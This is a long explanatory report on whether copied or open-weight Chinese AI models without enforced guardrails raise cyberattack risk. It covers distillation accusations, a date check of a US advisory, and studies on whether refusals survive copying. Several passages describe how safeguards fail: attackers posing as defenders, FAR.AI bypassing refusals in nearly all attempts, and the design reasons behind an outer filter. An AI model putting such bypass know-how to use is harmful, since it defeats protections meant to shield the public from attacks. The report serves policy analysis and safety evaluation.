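# Do open or copied frontier AI models without enforced guardrails abroad raise the risk of cyberattack?

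## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The strongest AI models can find flaws in software and write code that turns those flaws into break-ins. The American companies that make most of these models try to keep criminals and hostile states from using them this way by training the models to refuse and watching what customers do. Several Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download and alter, and the US government accuses those companies of building them partly by copying American ones. Security specialists, AI companies and governments spent much of 2026 arguing over whether this makes cyberattacks more likely or more harmful.

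Gal Elbaz, co-founder and chief technology officer of Oligo Security, made the case for worry in CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities* (2026). Elbaz said the scary part is that whoever copies a model gets all of its power and can use it without restraint, since "you don't have anyone that actually enforces those guardrails on the other side". Guardrails, or safeguards, are the measures that stop a model from helping people do harm.

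Elbaz was commenting on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post of 23 February. In it Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, collected in more than 16 million exchanges. (By September the US government was accusing six companies, in NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).) Anthropic argued that American companies build systems that prevent people from using AI for things like cyberattacks, and that illicitly copied models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". A foreign laboratory can then pass the unprotected model to its country's military and intelligence services, which can use it for offensive hacking. If the laboratory publishes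 the model, Anthropic said, "this risk multiplies", because no single government can control where it goes.

Anthropic first states that illicitly copied models "lack necessary safeguards", but a few lines later says only that they are unlikely to keep them. The post reports no test of the safeguards on any of the three laboratories' models. Anthropic wrote about safeguards being lost in copying, and Elbaz added that there is no one to put them back. That is a separate claim, because a copy could lose every safeguard and then get new ones from its new owner.

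Oligo and Anthropic both gain if people believe them. According to CyberScoop, Oligo calls itself an AI runtime security company, which means it sells protection for software while it is running. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and cheap copies undercut that business. Anthropic also used the same post to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it had long supported. In June it made the case again in a letter to US lawmakers, this time accusing the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic warned in the letter that copying would help Chinese companies sooner match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release.

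### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. It consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but that term strictly requires more, such as the training data and the right to use the model for any purpose.

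Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes it in the usual way, as a student model learning to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour. The student's developers send the teacher many questions, collect the answers, and adjust the student until it answers similarly. They don't need the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is distilling another company's model without that company's permission.

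Much of the argument depends on the difference between two kinds of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, so its effects are stored in the weights. Deployment safeguards operate outside the model. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, identity checks and account bans, and they work only while the developer controls access to the model.

Anthropic's Fable 5 had both trained refusals and an external filter. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix 2026), the security engineer Alex Stamos explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 come from the same base, but that Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive work. Anthropic then put a much simpler program in front of the model to read each request and cut the connection if the request looks malicious. The program is deliberately simple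 because a user can use a clever model's own reasoning to talk it into complying, while a simple filter should be harder to fool. Someone who obtained Fable's weights would get the trained refusals but not the filter.

Neither form can reliably tell an attacker from a defender, because both often make the same requests. teiss notes that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, which makes companies wary of loosening safeguards even when security staff complain that the safeguards hinder their work.

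An exploit is code or input that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI warns against conflating the two. An attack also takes more than a working exploit. Stamos, in KQED's *Anthropic's New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), describes a chain that runs from studying the target to breaking in, exploring the network, and stealing data or locking it up for ransom. A model might help with any or all of these stages.

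### Who agrees and who objects

Others in the security business have made much the same argument as Elbaz, though mostly about models that their makers published, whether or not copying was involved. The Beijing company Z.ai released one such open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June. Travis Lanham, founder and chief technology officer of Armadin, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that an attacker can run it locally without safeguards, adapt it to particular targets, and work with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Like Elbaz, Lanham runs a security company, and such companies do well when customers fear attacks.

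Stamos has used the same belief about open models both to warn of their danger and to argue for looser restrictions at home. He used to be Facebook's chief security officer and now works for Corridor, an AI security startup. In April he told KQED that an attacker who uses a closed American model leaves logs that police can obtain, and that things become "much more dangerous" once open-weight models catch up and attackers can run them unobserved. Two months later he organised an open letter against a US government order that had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One of his reasons, he said in the interview with Hendrix, was that Chinese models could already do what the government feared from Fable.

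Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He describes deliberate removal, which is a stronger charge than Anthropic's claim that the safeguards fail to carry over. Kratsios speaks for an administration that treats AI as a contest with China, and in the same memo he complains that copiers sell similar products for less.

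The best-known objector is Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. In July an AI agent broke into the company's systems. Staff asked a leading American model to help analyse the intrusion, but its safeguards hindered the work, so they used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same abilities without having to ask permission. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, went further, concluding that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do anyway.

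Delangue accepts that people can run open models without safeguards, and his argument relies on it. He disagrees with Elbaz about who benefits. Tom Uren, who writes a security policy newsletter, takes a position between theirs in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). He expects that someone will remove the safeguards from each new open model and that others will misuse the result, yet he opposes a US ban on foreign open models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in defence. He also reports a claim that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Closed laboratories have a business interest in such a ban, as Hugging Face does in opposing it.

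### Five premises

Elbaz's remark and Anthropic's post together make an argument with five premises. Each could turn out to be false on its own.

1. Abilities can be copied. By training on a frontier model's answers, an outsider can move a useful part of its hacking skill into another model. This would be false if copies picked up the teacher's style and did well on tests but could not manage the long, many-step work of a real intrusion. It would matter much less if the Chinese models owed their skill mainly to their makers' own research.

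2. Safeguards do not come with them. This would be false if the student learned the teacher's refusals along with its skills. Finding copies that refuse as reliably as the original would be enough to refute Anthropic's version. Kratsios's version is harder to refute, because the refusals would also have to survive an owner who wanted them gone.

3. Nobody abroad enforces new ones. Taken literally, a single foreign developer that trained its model to refuse attacks and policed its own service would refute this, as would a government that required such measures and checked them. A fairer reading is that nobody abroad enforces safeguards against hacking as strictly as the American laboratories do. Rules about political speech would not count. The American standard is itself mostly company policy: Bengio and colleagues found in February that most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary.

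4. Attackers use the result. This would be false if attackers stayed with American closed models, reaching them through false accounts and trick prompts, or did without AI.

5. It lets them do more than they otherwise could. The term for this is marginal uplift: what a model adds to an attacker's success beyond the best alternative already available. An attack that used an open model does not establish it. If the same people could have done the same damage with ordinary hacking tools, or with a closed model whose safeguards they had fooled, the uplift would be nil.

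The argument also assumes, without saying so, that defenders will not gain more from these models than attackers do. Delangue attacks this assumption. If defenders did gain more, the overall risk could fall even if all five premises held. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicts that both sides will gain, with attackers using AI to find and automatically exploit flaws in all sorts of systems, and defenders using it to find and patch many of those flaws.

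### Routes and users

Not every unrestricted model comes about by copying, and the premises do different work depending on where the model came from.

Copying through outputs is the route Anthropic described, and it needs all five. The copier ends up with a new model, possibly a weaker one, and decides what safeguards it gets. A laboratory could copy Claude, keep the result on its own servers and carefully enforce rules on how customers use it. Anthropic would then have a commercial complaint, but the security argument would mostly fail.

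The risk from open release doesn't depend on copying, because published weights give attackers the same opportunity even if the company invented everything itself. A government or a developer can insist on safeguards before release, but afterwards there is no service to monitor and no account to ban. Z.ai conceded that it won't be able to control how people modify GLM-5.2's successor once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same would be true of an American company, so "the other side", in Elbaz's phrase, depends more on who holds the weights than on which country they live in. When a laboratory copies a model and then publishes its copy, it combines the two routes, and Anthropic says the risk multiplies in this case.

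Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model with all its capabilities and its trained refusals, but without the developer's filters and monitoring. Neither Elbaz nor Anthropic's post discussed theft, but a June memo described by GovExec (2026) directs US officials to work with companies on keeping advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised". Neither blocking distillation nor banning open release would prevent theft.

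It also matters who the attacker is, because states don't need a model to be publicly released to get it. Just Security points to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which gives commercial technology a path into the armed forces, so a model closed to the public could still reach military hackers. Such states already employ skilled people, so any uplift would have to come from greater speed or scale.

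Organised criminals have money, some skill, and good reason to avoid leaving records with an American company. If they run an open model on their own machines, they avoid the logs that Stamos described. Open release would therefore seem to change more for them than for the other two kinds of user.

The most common fear is that these models will let people with little skill carry out cyberattacks, and experts disagree about how hard that would be. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that far fewer people can run a leading model than can download one, because running it takes expensive hardware. In his view, such tools will strengthen the best attackers without arming every teenager. Stamos told Hendrix that GLM-5.2 is too big for a home computer, but that plenty of companies will run it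 for customers cheaply. (Those companies could keep logs, so an attacker who rents the model this way may not go unobserved.) Stamos thinks that someone who knows nothing about security still can't do much with these systems, but someone who knows a little can do a lot. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint is more doubtful about what people with a little knowledge can do. He told Axios that criminals badly want to use AI to attack on a massive scale, but that the skill this takes "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

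## How much of a frontier model's ability can be copied through its answers?

Copying a model through its answers uses the same procedure as training a model on any other text. The developer adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more likely. Take a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

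L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For each token in the teacher's answer, the formula takes the probability that the student, with its current weights θ, gave to that token after the question and the answer so far. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the student was certain of every token the teacher wrote, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so developers also use it to train on solutions they pay human experts to write.

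Quanta Magazine traces distillation to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. In the original method, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token, so it also learns which alternatives came close. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this isn't possible through a commercial service, because the companies don't show customers the necessary information. An outsider has to train the student on the teacher's text alone.

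A model's written output can pass on much of its ability. DeepSeek showed this when it used plain fine-tuning to train compact Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its own model, R1, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The reasoning is the valuable part because a bare answer leaves out most of the steps that led to it. This is why many American developers hide their models' reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

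Imitation works less well on long tasks. The student model is trained on the teacher's successful attempts, so after a mistake of its own it may be in a situation that none of the collected answers covers. A network intrusion with dozens of steps offers many chances to make such a mistake.

Reinforcement learning helps here because the student learns from its own attempts. It tries a problem many times, a grader scores each try, and training makes the high-scoring tries more likely. A simple program can grade some problems, for instance by running the student's code against a set of tests. Others need judgement, and a stronger model can grade those. CNAS contrasts checking that 1 + 2 = 3, which takes no skill, with judging whether someone has correctly converted a whole codebase to another programming language. A copier can therefore use a teacher model's grades as well as its answers. According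 to CNAS, the teacher can also make up practice tasks and clean errors out of training data.

### The accusations

In February Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use. It attributed more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which targeted tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000. It targeted reasoning, and also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

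The White House made the same accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios told federal agencies in a memo that mostly China-based actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported. In the memo, quoted in Lebovic (2026), *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, he wrote that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

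Uren reports that in a June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is well above the February figure for three companies combined. Anthropic feared that Chinese companies would soon match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. That model was not on general sale, so Alibaba would presumably have been copying weaker Claude models and building on what it got.

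In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling its new model, Kimi K3, from Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew.

The most sweeping accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it directed them.

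### The replies

Chinese officials have denied the US claims. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

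China's Ministry of Commerce gave more arguments against the K3 accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the American side had no actual evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had appeared after the American ones. The spokesperson also called the American position a double standard, saying that many US companies distill Chinese models for their own research. The timing argument is fair for K3, as the dates below show. The alleged double standard is irrelevant here, because distillation can pass on dangerous skills even if it is common.

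The companies have said less about the charge itself. Uren's account of the Alibaba letter includes no reply from Alibaba. Moonshot credits K3 to its own engineering. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, Moonshot used an architecture it had developed itself and turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as with its previous model. This could all be true even if K3 also learned from Claude's answers, because a model's architecture is separate from its training data.

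OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were supposedly copied, was also cautious. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Checking the advisory against the calendar

The September advisory is the most detailed public accusation, and anyone can check part of it. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. The table lists those twelve models alongside the release dates of V3 and R1.

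| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini |
| **DeepSeek V3** | **December 2024** |
| **DeepSeek R1** | **January 2025** |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025 if GPT-4.1 nano |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
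| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Nine of the twelve came out after R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train it. The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek kept updating V3 until December 2025 and could have used all twelve for the last update. But it last updated R1 in May 2025, before four of the twelve existed, and a model released at the end of September came too late to count as "mid-2025".

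The same problem undermines the agencies' remark about cost. They call DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from the report on the original V3, published in December 2024, when at most three of the listed teacher models were available.

The agencies' account has other, smaller oddities. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, though later versions of M2 could have used it. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI shut down in January 2024, and GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify. StepFun's list is more plausible. Its newest teacher is GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to 11 December 2025, inside the period the agencies give.

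The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company withdrew the model on 12 June under US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. By then Fable had been on sale for about eighteen days, which is enough time to collect many answers but very little to rebuild a frontier model around them. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today* that training on Fable's answers probably had no impact on K3, though it could help future models.

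The copying may still have happened. Anthropic described evidence for three of the companies months earlier, and the agencies may well hold records they can't publish. The most likely explanation is that someone combined all the traffic traced to each company and attributed it to that company's best-known models. If so, the advisory is decent evidence that these companies queried American models on a large scale, but it doesn't reliably show what any particular Chinese model gained from it.

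The agencies list the skills that each of the five companies sought, and none of the lists includes finding software flaws or writing exploits. Neither skill was among the targets that Anthropic named in February. The skills listed for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing, question answering, coaching and agent functions. Moonshot sought software engineering, mathematics and training techniques, while Alibaba sought software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation. MiniMax sought reasoning and software engineering, and StepFun sought coding and agent skills.

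### How much does it contribute?

Lambert made the first public estimate of the volume. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts Moonshot and MiniMax together at 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this amount could meaningfully improve a model, since the team behind Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model imitates good answers. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. If his assumption also holds for Alibaba, its campaign yielded about 290 to 720 billion tokens.

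CNAS used the same estimate to argue that the effect is large, but the arithmetic doesn't support its claim that the copied data exceeded R1's "by orders of magnitude". CNAS divided the total among the three companies and compared the result with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on example answers. An equal third would be between 50 and 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times R1's figure, and the actual shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's dataset.

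The stage of training at which copied answers are useful matters more than their volume, and Lambert has become more sceptical over time about how much they help. In February he wrote that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in the Chinese laboratories' later-stage training, though it could greatly improve particular skills. By the summer he was arguing that it matters less and less. He says copied answers help a model get started in a new field, but developers then have much more work to do, mostly filtering data and running reinforcement learning. They can't do most of the reinforcement learning with another model's text, because the model being trained has to generate its own attempts. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Teams building open models have had trouble updating their training recipes to use the newest models, and a smaller, unexpected one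 sometimes works better.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case, citing an experiment by DeepSeek. Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained a version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on copied reasoning. That version was less efficient and a little odd, but it learned to reason. The developer thinks Chinese laboratories copy American models mainly because it is much cheaper than paying experts to write solutions, and that they could hire experts in China if they had to. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that an end to copying would set some companies back temporarily, and would hurt small independent laboratories more than big technology firms.

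Lambert and the Zyphra developer both distill other models in their own work, so they have reason to play down distillation, but they also know from experience what it does.

CNAS's main evidence that copying works is that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market keep doing it, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them. CNAS cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must break free of their "reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is underdeveloped. It also points to limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation improved a publicly available model on specific benchmarks. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 document a deliberate effort to copy the step-by-step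 reasoning of leading models, and that researchers tied to the military and the defence industry did much of the related work on avoiding detection.

This is good evidence that Chinese developers find distillation worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they depend on it, because a company will copy answers if that is cheaper than buying them from experts, even if the experts' answers would have worked just as well. Users also noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a signal that Moonshot had trained it on Anthropic's data, and Lambert explains such slips the same way. The slips are some evidence of where the training text came from, but not of how much worse the model would have been without it.

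Both sides accept that copying saves time and money, but they disagree about how much. CNAS explains why outsiders can't settle the question. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the company's own data, and the copied data is spread across several American providers. Each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers' training records would show which examples came from which teacher model and when they were used, and perhaps the results of trial runs without them. Without those records, the agencies' word "core" is a judgement they haven't supported publicly.

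### Do refusals leave a gap in the copy?

For cyberattack risk, which abilities a student model copies matters more than how much it copies overall. A teacher model with safeguards answers nearly every ordinary programming question but refuses many requests for help with attacks. A student model trained on its answers should therefore learn to code and to use tools over many steps far more readily than it learns advanced exploitation.

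The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* applies this reasoning to K3. Moonshot advertised general performance close to the best American models, but in tests by British and American government institutes, K3 scored less than half as well as those models at developing exploits for a web browser. It did rather better at working its way through a simulated company network. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the tests measured skills that a copier could hardly have seen through the public service.

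Other explanations also fit. Lambert mentions a physics benchmark on which the American laboratories are also far ahead, and CNAS says that Chinese models lag on tests of abstract puzzles, even though American models don't refuse either kind of task. If Chinese models fall behind on several kinds of hard problems, K3's weakness at exploits may be part of that broader lag. CNAS also warns that a company that chose to spend its limited resources on other skills would show the same pattern as one that copied those skills.

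Lebovic tested GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model from the spring of 2026, on ten private scenarios in which a model has to rediscover and exploit real flaws, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Z.ai had allegedly distilled. Opus's score would understate its skill if it declined some of the tasks, and newer American models still beat GLM-5.1. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the White House's view that a copy must be worse than the original. Lambert gives another example from inside Anthropic, where a Claude Sonnet model that had learned partly from the larger Opus was for a time the company's best.

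A student model can surpass its teacher because its developer can keep training it beyond the copied answers. Hacking suits this further training unusually well because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so a program can grade each attempt. With computing power, realistic practice systems and good engineers, a laboratory could develop attack skills even if the teacher model refused to demonstrate them. Copied coding skill would give it a better starting point.

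Moonshot's account of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, supports the same conclusion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and reports gains in every field. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. If that account is right, cutting off access to Claude after July would not have prevented most of the improvement. But the account is Moonshot's own, and reinforcement learning can still borrow from another developer's model by using it as the grader. Moonshot also had months to use Fable's answers for K3.1 Pro, compared with eighteen days for K3.

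Anthropic did not say in its February post how many of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were about breaking into systems, or how many of those requests Claude refused. It should be able to get both numbers from its own records, without Moonshot's help, and they would help narrow the question.

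## Do safeguards survive copying or open release?

Whether a safeguard survives depends on what kind it is and how the new owner got the model. Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, doesn't have to produce an unsafe copy. If someone distilling Claude asks it for help with an attack, Claude may refuse, and a student trained on enough of these refusals would learn to refuse too.

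Besides refusal training and deployment safeguards, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

| Safeguard | If someone copies the model through its answers | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, identity checks, bans | Stay with the original developer, though the copier can build its own | Stay on the developer's service, though other hosts can add their own |
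| Refusal training | May carry over in part if the collected answers include refusals | Comes with the weights, but users can reverse it |
| Removing dangerous training data | The teacher can't pass on what it never learned, but the copier can train on other material | Comes with the weights and is harder to reverse |

DeepSeek tested its R1 model with and without the "risk control system" that is part of the company's service (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Without the system, R1 gave unsafe answers more than 20% of the time. With it, the rate was around 10%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in the same test, but the service also declined about a quarter of all requests. People who downloaded R1 got the model without the system.

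### Do distilled models inherit refusals?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies, asserts in an issue brief that distilled models keep strong coding skills but learn "little, if any" of their source models' safety training. The brief gives no measurements. Just Security claims only that safeguards "do not necessarily transfer".

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) compared a student model directly with its teacher. The student was a general model, LLaMA-3 8B, trained on answers from a medical model, Meditron-7B, without any added examples meant to teach safety. Given 50 harmful medical requests, the teacher failed to refuse 14%, the original LLaMA-3 78% and the student 94%. The student hadn't picked up its teacher's refusals, and it had lost most of the few that LLaMA-3 started with.

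These are small models, and the gap between 78% and 94% is only eight requests. The researchers also used an automated classifier to measure how often each model's output was unsafe. The student again did worst, with 86% of its output rated unsafe, but the teacher, at 66%, did worse than the original LLaMA-3, at 46%. A teacher that refuses 86% of harmful requests could hardly give unsafe answers to 66% of them, so at least one of the two measures is probably unreliable.

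Other researchers have also found that training on harmless material can weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became better at their tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than full training. They expect full training to have the same effect, though perhaps not to the same degree.

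The loss of safeguards from distillation can be small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with the models DeepSeek had started from. On a Chinese-language test, two measures of refusal fell by 1.29% and 4.93%. The researchers then gave the distilled models extra safety training, which raised both measures above their levels before distillation, so a new owner can evidently repair this kind of damage if it wants to.

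Distillation can also make a model refuse more. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.52% for comparable models with ordinary instruction training. In one test that tried to draw out private information, the distilled models leaked it about half the time and the ordinary models almost every time. But the distilled models declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would have been sensible.

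An experiment with planted refusals suggests why refusals in particular copy badly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, which they did almost every time. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' full token probabilities inherited substantially more. An outside copier has only the text. The planted trigger is artificial, but ordinary refusals are similarly conditional. A student's training data includes refusals only if someone has asked the teacher for something it declines, and a company collecting programming answers has little reason to make such requests or to keep the refusals it gets.

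A developer who wants a student model to refuse harmful requests can use distillation to teach it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher adjusted to refuse nearly all instructions, even harmless ones, and its students learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless instructions too. Distilling safety may weaken the student's reasoning, though. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled DeepSeek model became 25.3% safer after training on safety data from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but the student became worse at reasoning in every such pairing of different model families. A company that copies a model for its skill would not want to weaken its reasoning.

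These experiments make Anthropic's phrase "unlikely to retain" a reasonable expectation, but they don't support the Frontier Model Forum's stronger "little, if any." Anthropic's claim is still an assumption for copies of Claude, because none of the researchers compared Claude with a model that an accused company had trained on Claude's answers. None of the results above comes from a test of hacking requests alone, either. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that people who evaluate distillation usually check whether the student kept the teacher's skills, but not whether it kept the safety training.

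### What leading Chinese models refuse

A finished commercial model also has whatever refusal training its own maker gave it. How the model behaves matters more for judging the risk of attack than where its refusals came from.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and reported the results in May in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every dangerous request they made directly, including requests for help with cyberattacks. When they tried to get around the refusals, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and the model remained nearly as capable as usual. One of their methods had been public since the previous version of the model and still worked unchanged.

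FAR.AI found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% after they bypassed its safeguards (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic lists both DeepSeek and Moonshot as copiers, yet both of these models clearly have refusal training. If they count as copies, that contradicts the bluntest version of Anthropic's claim, that copied models lack safeguards. FAR.AI's tests show that the refusals are easy to bypass, but not whether they came from Claude's answers or the companies' own work. Closed American models have this weakness too. FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,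 it didn't*. xAI and Google can fix these models because they run on the companies' own servers, but nobody can fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The results are quite different when testers give these models hacking tasks to carry out. SaferAI, another safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve good or harmful ends. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. This is the most direct public comparison of refusals between a leading Chinese open model and an American closed one.

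Government tests of Moonshot's models had similar results. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). American models were tested without their outer safeguards, so the results don't show which country's models refuse more. In December, AISI reported that K3.1 Pro hadn't refused any of its hacking tasks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The testers used the model as Moonshot had released it and needed no bypass (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026).

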